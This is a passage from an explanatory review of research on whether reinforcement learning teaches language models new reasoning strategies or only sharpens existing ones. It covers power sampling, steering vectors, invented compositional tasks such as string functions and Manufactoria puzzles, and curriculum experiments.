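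The sampler may also have worked less well on long responses. Zhang and colleagues kept the original 16 blocks and ten attempts per block but raised the length limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens, so each block was 512 tokens long. Karan and Du warn that longer blocks need more attempts. On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. Language models often assign high probability to repetitive text, so a method that favours likely text may also favour repetition. Testing more attempts per block would help show whether the sampler or the sharpened distribution caused these failures.

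A perfect sampler could fail on AIME even if training had taught the model nothing new. Suppose that 1% of a base model's responses use a method that is right 90% of the time, and the rest use one that is right 10% of the time. Rewarding correct answers makes the rare method more common. Power sampling does not use information about which answers are correct, so it could easily make the rare method rarer. The AIME result is therefore evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning only makes likely responses more likely, but not against the idea that training selects, through reward, among methods the base model already uses.

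### Learning when to use a skill

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, argue that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning traces into 5 to 15 kinds of step, using patterns in the model's activations. For each kind, they found a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activations.

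The base model then generated text while the trained model ran alongside it. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the program used the trained model's activations to determine the kind of step and added the matching vector to the base model. The base model still produced the token, unlike in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

Venhoff and colleagues tested four models trained by reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5 base models. On average, steering recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models, while changing only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces, it recovered only 11%. They conclude that fine-tuning on another model's traces can install new skills, whereas reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to use skills it already has.

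For two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, steering recovered about 77% of the difference on two benchmarks, but only 20% to 28% when the program chose the kind of step at random. Steering with random vectors of the same size made the base model perform worse than no steering.

The average includes weaker results for the larger models on harder problems. For the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning, steering recovered 88% and 94% of the difference on GSM8K, but only about 50% to 60% on two harder problem sets. Up to half of the improvement on those sets could come from better skills, new skills, or finer decisions about timing than a few vectors can express.

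The vectors also carry information from training. Venhoff and colleagues fitted them so that the steered base model would predict the trained model's next token, and the trained model still determined when to apply them. A handful of vectors can't encode the answer to each problem, so they are better evidence about the base model than borrowed tokens are. But a vector that makes a base model check its work doesn't show how often the model would do so unaided, and the fifth premise depends on that rate.

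Deciding where to intervene may not require the trained model. Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's uncertainty was a good guide to where training had changed its predictions most. Working out which token to write there was much harder. The two findings are compatible, since starting a check at an uncertain point is itself a choice of token.

To test timing more directly, Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the base model borrow only the reflective tokens, at the points where the trained model would use them, and comparing the result with a rule that inserts them equally often. The algebra team could do this with substitution checks. If checks helped only at the points the trained model chose, timing would matter, but the base model might still be unable to find those points. To test that, the team could train a small classifier to choose the points, using only the base model's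 responses and whether their answers were correct. If its choices worked as well as the trained model's, the base model's responses would have contained enough information to learn when to check.

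## Experiments that point to teaching

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model a strategy comes from invented tasks, where researchers can start with a model that almost always fails. GRPO cannot reinforce a complete solution that never appears in a rollout. But it can reinforce partial successes, such as a correct answer to a shorter problem or a program that passes some of its tests, and this can make the complete solution likely enough to appear in later rollouts.

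### How partial successes add up

Suppose that a problem takes ten steps and that the model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all ten right about once in 170,000 attempts, so a run on ten-step problems alone would have almost nothing to reinforce. If the training set also contains one-step problems, about 94% of groups of eight answers to them will include both right and wrong ones, and training can start to improve the single steps. The chance of completing all ten then rises much faster than the accuracy of each step:

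| Accuracy per step | All ten steps correct | Groups of eight with a complete solution |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0006% | 0.005% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 20% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 99.9% |

Once each step is right 70% of the time, one group in five contains a complete solution. The model then earns reward on the ten-step problems themselves, which can help push the accuracy of each step towards 95%.

Whether this counts as teaching depends on what the base model could already do. If it already got each step right 70% of the time, it would produce about 2,900 complete solutions in 102,400 rollouts, which is plenty for training to select from. And if it already attempted the steps in the right order, training may only have made an existing method more reliable.

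### Training on single steps only

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang and colleagues tested this arithmetic on four invented algebra systems. In one, each element is a sequence of three letters. To combine two elements, the model adds the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting A as 0 and wrapping round after Z. For example, A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The other systems use knitting instructions, a Rubik's cube and disguised base-seven arithmetic. The team trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on problems with one operation, then tested them on problems with two to five.

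Before training, a model had failed some of the longer problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on those they solved was about 60%. No training problem had more than one operation, so training cannot have found and reinforced complete solutions to the longer ones, which makes the claim of a new ability credible.

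This result is weaker evidence of a new strategy. Accuracy on whole problems closely followed the product of the step accuracies (correlations between 0.69 and 0.96), and Wang and colleagues conclude that the new abilities reduce to mastery of the single steps. A model that already worked through expressions one operation at a time, but often made mistakes, would produce the same pattern. To rule this out, the team could count how often the untrained models attempted the operations in a valid order, whether or not they got them right.

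### Composing invented functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model could learn to combine steps it already knew. They invented 25 functions that change a string and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeats and func_15 puts brackets around each character. To work out func_15(func_16('aab')), the model must first reduce "aab" to "ab" and then bracket each letter.

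In the first stage of the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved single-function problems with the definitions in the prompt. The team then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed from the prompts, so that it learned what each function name meant. In the second stage, the team trained copies of this model on different problems or by different methods, without showing the definitions again. The tests combined functions that the team had left out of the second stage, so a model could not pass by memorising particular pairs.

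| Second stage | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct two-function solutions | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two functions | 64% | 27% |

The two reinforcement learning runs are an environment ablation, and the gap in their results shows that the two-function problems mattered. The fine-tuning run is a supervised control on the same problems, and its poor results suggest that imitating correct solutions was not enough. This comparison doesn't show why, because GRPO also trains on wrong answers and draws new responses at every step.

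The models' mistakes also changed. Yuan and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classify responses to three-function problems. After the first stage, more than half of the responses ignored the composition, for example by analysing only one function, and more than a third misread how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on two functions, no responses ignored the composition, and the most common failure was a mistake within a single function. This shift in errors is better evidence of a change in method than a rise in accuracy alone.

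Composition was probably not new to the model. Before training, it could solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, and its accuracy on three-function problems was about 5%, so training could select from complete examples of composition. The results on longer problems are better evidence of teaching. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, base models caught up as the number of attempts increased. Training had included no problems with more than two functions, so the model had built the longer solutions from shorter ones.

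Yuan and colleagues tested whether the model had learned a general ability to combine steps by seeing whether its training transferred to a different task. They first fine-tuned a model on the basic skills of both the string task and the Countdown number game. It solved 17% of Countdown problems with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on single string functions, it solved about 20%, and after reinforcement learning on a mixture of one- and two-function string problems, it solved 35%. Neither run included Countdown, so most of the gain came from practice at combining string functions. The same practice did not help a model that had not learned the basic skills of Countdown.

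### A puzzle the model never solved

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced DELTA, a collection of programming tasks that includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the model has to write a program, in a language the researchers invented, that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

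Ordinary GRPO made no progress because only programs that passed every test earned a reward, and all the answers in each group scored zero. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of tests passed. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, with complete solutions still extremely rare. They then resumed training from a checkpoint of this run with the all-or-nothing reward. Fewer than 1% of programs passed every test for about 450 steps, and then the success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

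The sudden jump is not evidence of teaching, since steady selection of a rare strategy can also produce one. The initial failure isn't conclusive either. The model failed all 128 attempts on each of 100 test puzzles, but those 12,800 failures only put its average success rate below about 1 in 4,300. At 48 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, the final 450 steps alone drew about 346,000 rollouts, enough for about 80 successes at that rate.

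The stalled run is more convincing. It used the same model, puzzles and all-or-nothing reward, but without the period of partial credit, and its performance never improved much. Partial credit seems to have got the model to write complete solutions often enough for GRPO to reinforce them.

Another comparison changed the problems instead of the reward. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. One family also involved matching patterns on the tape, and the model went on to solve nearly all of the target puzzles. The other involved reading the tape as a binary number, and the model's success rate on the target puzzles stayed low. The model therefore needed practice at something close to the missing skill, not just at puzzles of similar difficulty.

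Partial credit does not always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the model came to pass a modestly larger share of tests but never wrote a complete solution.

The invented language makes it unlikely that the model had memorised the programs, but it may still have known the strategy. Computer science textbooks teach how to find a sequence by tracking how much of it has appeared so far. The model may have lacked only a way to express this method in the new language. Sampling the untrained model with a worked solution to a different kind of puzzle in the prompt would help to show whether it also lacked the strategy.

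### Known pretraining data

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided most of this uncertainty by pretraining their own models, each with 100 million parameters. They generated arithmetic word problems, such as counting the animals in a zoo, from diagrams showing which quantities depend on which. Pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. A program checked each step of a solution against the diagram, and a solution counted as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

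The team then trained copies of the model with GRPO on problems of different lengths. On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy but never raised pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20. The benefit disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

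The base model almost never solved the longest problems within 128 attempts, and the successful run did not train on them. As in the ten-step example, learning to solve shorter problems enabled the model to solve longer ones. Control over the pretraining data and checks on every step make it credible that this ability is new. But a problem with 16 operations may need only the same method as one with eight, applied for longer.

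A second experiment measured how much prior exposure the model needed. Pretraining included problems with up to 20 operations in one story setting, but only two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then covered both settings and all lengths. The model failed to carry its skills over to the second setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but at 1% it learned to solve even 20-operation problems there.

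If the 1% refers to tokens, it amounts to 100 million of the 10 billion pretraining tokens, all spent on very simple problems, so the exposure was not necessarily small. A natural strategy might need more or less. The result shows that pretraining can supply the basic steps without examples of the long solutions that later training produces.

The team also compared the structure of correct solutions in the second setting with structures from the first. Solutions to the longer problems were often unlike those in the first setting, which suggests that the model wasn't just copying. But longer problems have more possible structures, so some of this difference would arise anyway.

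### Which training examples must be present

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the easy examples can be essential. The model is given two separate chains of points and a starting point on one of them, and must output the last point of that chain. It may output other points first, but only its final answer earns reward. The efficient strategy is to follow the chain one point at a time.

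If a fixed share of the training examples start close to the end of a chain, the model learns this strategy in a time that grows only polynomially with the chain's length, and the strategy also works on longer chains. If every example starts far from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with the length.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that at each step the model has a 10% chance of jumping to a random place and otherwise moves forward. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish on either chain. From three steps away, it avoids a jump 73% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.865. If training reduces the chance of a jump to 9%, the average reward rises by about 0.012, which is a useful training signal. From 100 steps away, the model almost always jumps, and the same improvement raises the reward by only about 0.00003, which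 is almost no signal.

This is a clear case of teaching in principle. If the untrained model moves forward 60% of the time, its chance of following a 100-step chain without a wrong move is about $0.6^{100}$, or less than one in $10^{22}$. No real training run would sample a chain with no wrong moves. But the proof requires the untrained model to move forward more often than backward, so training strengthens a preference that already exists. The proof also covers only a one-layer model that lacks many components of real models.

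Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using systems of arithmetic equations with a difficulty from 1 to 15. They measured accuracy on the hardest problems after three kinds of training:

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained on difficulties up to 10 did far better on the hardest problems than the model trained only on those problems. Easy examples still helped in another comparison that held constant the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems, so variety alone does not explain the result. Training only on very easy problems did not work.

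On a restricted version of the task, 98 of 100 correct solutions from the trained model followed the same efficient procedure, tracing the equations back from the target and then calculating forward. To show that training instilled this procedure, the team would also have to report how often the untrained model used it.

### Whether composition comes from pretraining

A sceptic can accept all these results and still argue that the models learned to combine steps during pretraining. Llama and Qwen have presumably seen a lot of code in which one function takes another's output, and many solutions in which each line uses the previous result. On this view, reinforcement learning improves the single steps and selects an existing, general habit of chaining them.

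*Select and Improve* (2026) supports this objection. Its problems chain together several calculations in a finite number system. When the model's fine-tuning data included two-part problems, reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts produced large improvements. When the data included no two-part problems, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model could do the separate calculations. The paper notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

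The theorem suggests a possible explanation. Yuan and colleagues included two-function problems in reinforcement learning, but the runs in *Select and Improve* started with three-part problems. A model that had never seen a two-part example may have solved too few of these to learn from them. Adding two-part problems to the reinforcement learning stage, but not to fine-tuning, would test this. If the model then learned to handle longer chains, the original runs lacked a short enough first step. If it still failed, that would strengthen the case that composition has to come from earlier training.

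Training a model on separate skills often doesn't teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematics problems, found that after reinforcement learning, models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each of two skills but in almost all cases failed when a problem required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks carries over to the single skills more reliably than the reverse. Wang and colleagues did get longer solutions from single-step training, but their problems are expressions that a model can work through one operation at a time, whereas the problems in *OMEGA* require it to work out how two different skills fit together.

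The best reply to the objection comes from models with known pretraining data. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a model pretrained on chains of simple symbol replacements and then rewarded only for correct final answers. The rewarded model learned to solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples. Fine-tuning on correct solutions helped only at first, much as it had for Yuan and colleagues. But the model had seen chains in pretraining, so it had already learned to do one replacement after another.

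Despite this objection, the experiments show that training can produce particular long solutions that the starting model would almost never have completed, but they don't show that an environment can teach a model to combine steps if it has never combined any.

### From invented tasks to natural problems

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their string functions may not capture the complexity of real reasoning, where skills have less clear boundaries. Teaching is also easier to detect with invented tasks, because researchers choose problems on which the base model fails. A large model trained on ordinary mathematics has probably already seen most useful strategies, so the environment has less to teach it.

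Large mixtures of problems may also prevent partial successes from building up. Sun and colleagues argue that a hard problem in a large mixture comes up too rarely for training to make progress on it. With 100,000 problems and 128 prompts per step, each problem appears about once in 780 steps. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight attempts each time it appears, it will solve that problem about once in 98,000 steps. Practice on related problems could still help, but only if the mixture contains the right ones.

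*Composition-RL* (2026) comes closer to ordinary training by joining existing problems so that the second requires the answer to the first. The researchers trained models of four sizes on either the original problems or joined pairs, then tested them on chains of three. Training on pairs raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40% to 69% and the 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%, which shows that the choice of problems matters for larger models too. But models trained without pairs already solved 40% to 70% of the chains, so the ability to combine problems was not new.

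Longer solutions can also look like new strategies. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separates length from structure in Countdown by drawing each solution as a tree of operations. For example, $(a+b) \times (c-d)$ has two short branches, while $a - (b \times (c+d))$ has one long branch on the right. Both have three operations, so counting operations would not distinguish them. The models learned to solve problems whose trees had shapes absent from training, which suggests that they had combined familiar parts in new ways. They learned to solve problems with balanced trees first, and those with long right branches remained difficult.

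Even on invented tasks, trained models still fail at some kinds of new problem. Sun and colleagues also trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It learned to combine features it had practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity, and solved 60% to 70% of these new combinations. It solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as recognising that a ball's path would repeat forever. *OMEGA* reports similar failures in mathematics.

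The algebra team could look for teaching in its own environment by testing whether easy problems make a harder strategy possible. It would first need to establish, with a large sample and several prompts, that its base model practically never checks systems of three equations. It could then train one copy on systems of one, two and three equations, and another only on systems of three. If only the first copy learned to check systems of three, the smaller systems must have helped build the strategy. A third copy, trained only on systems of one and two equations, would show whether the habit could spread to larger systems without any practice on them.
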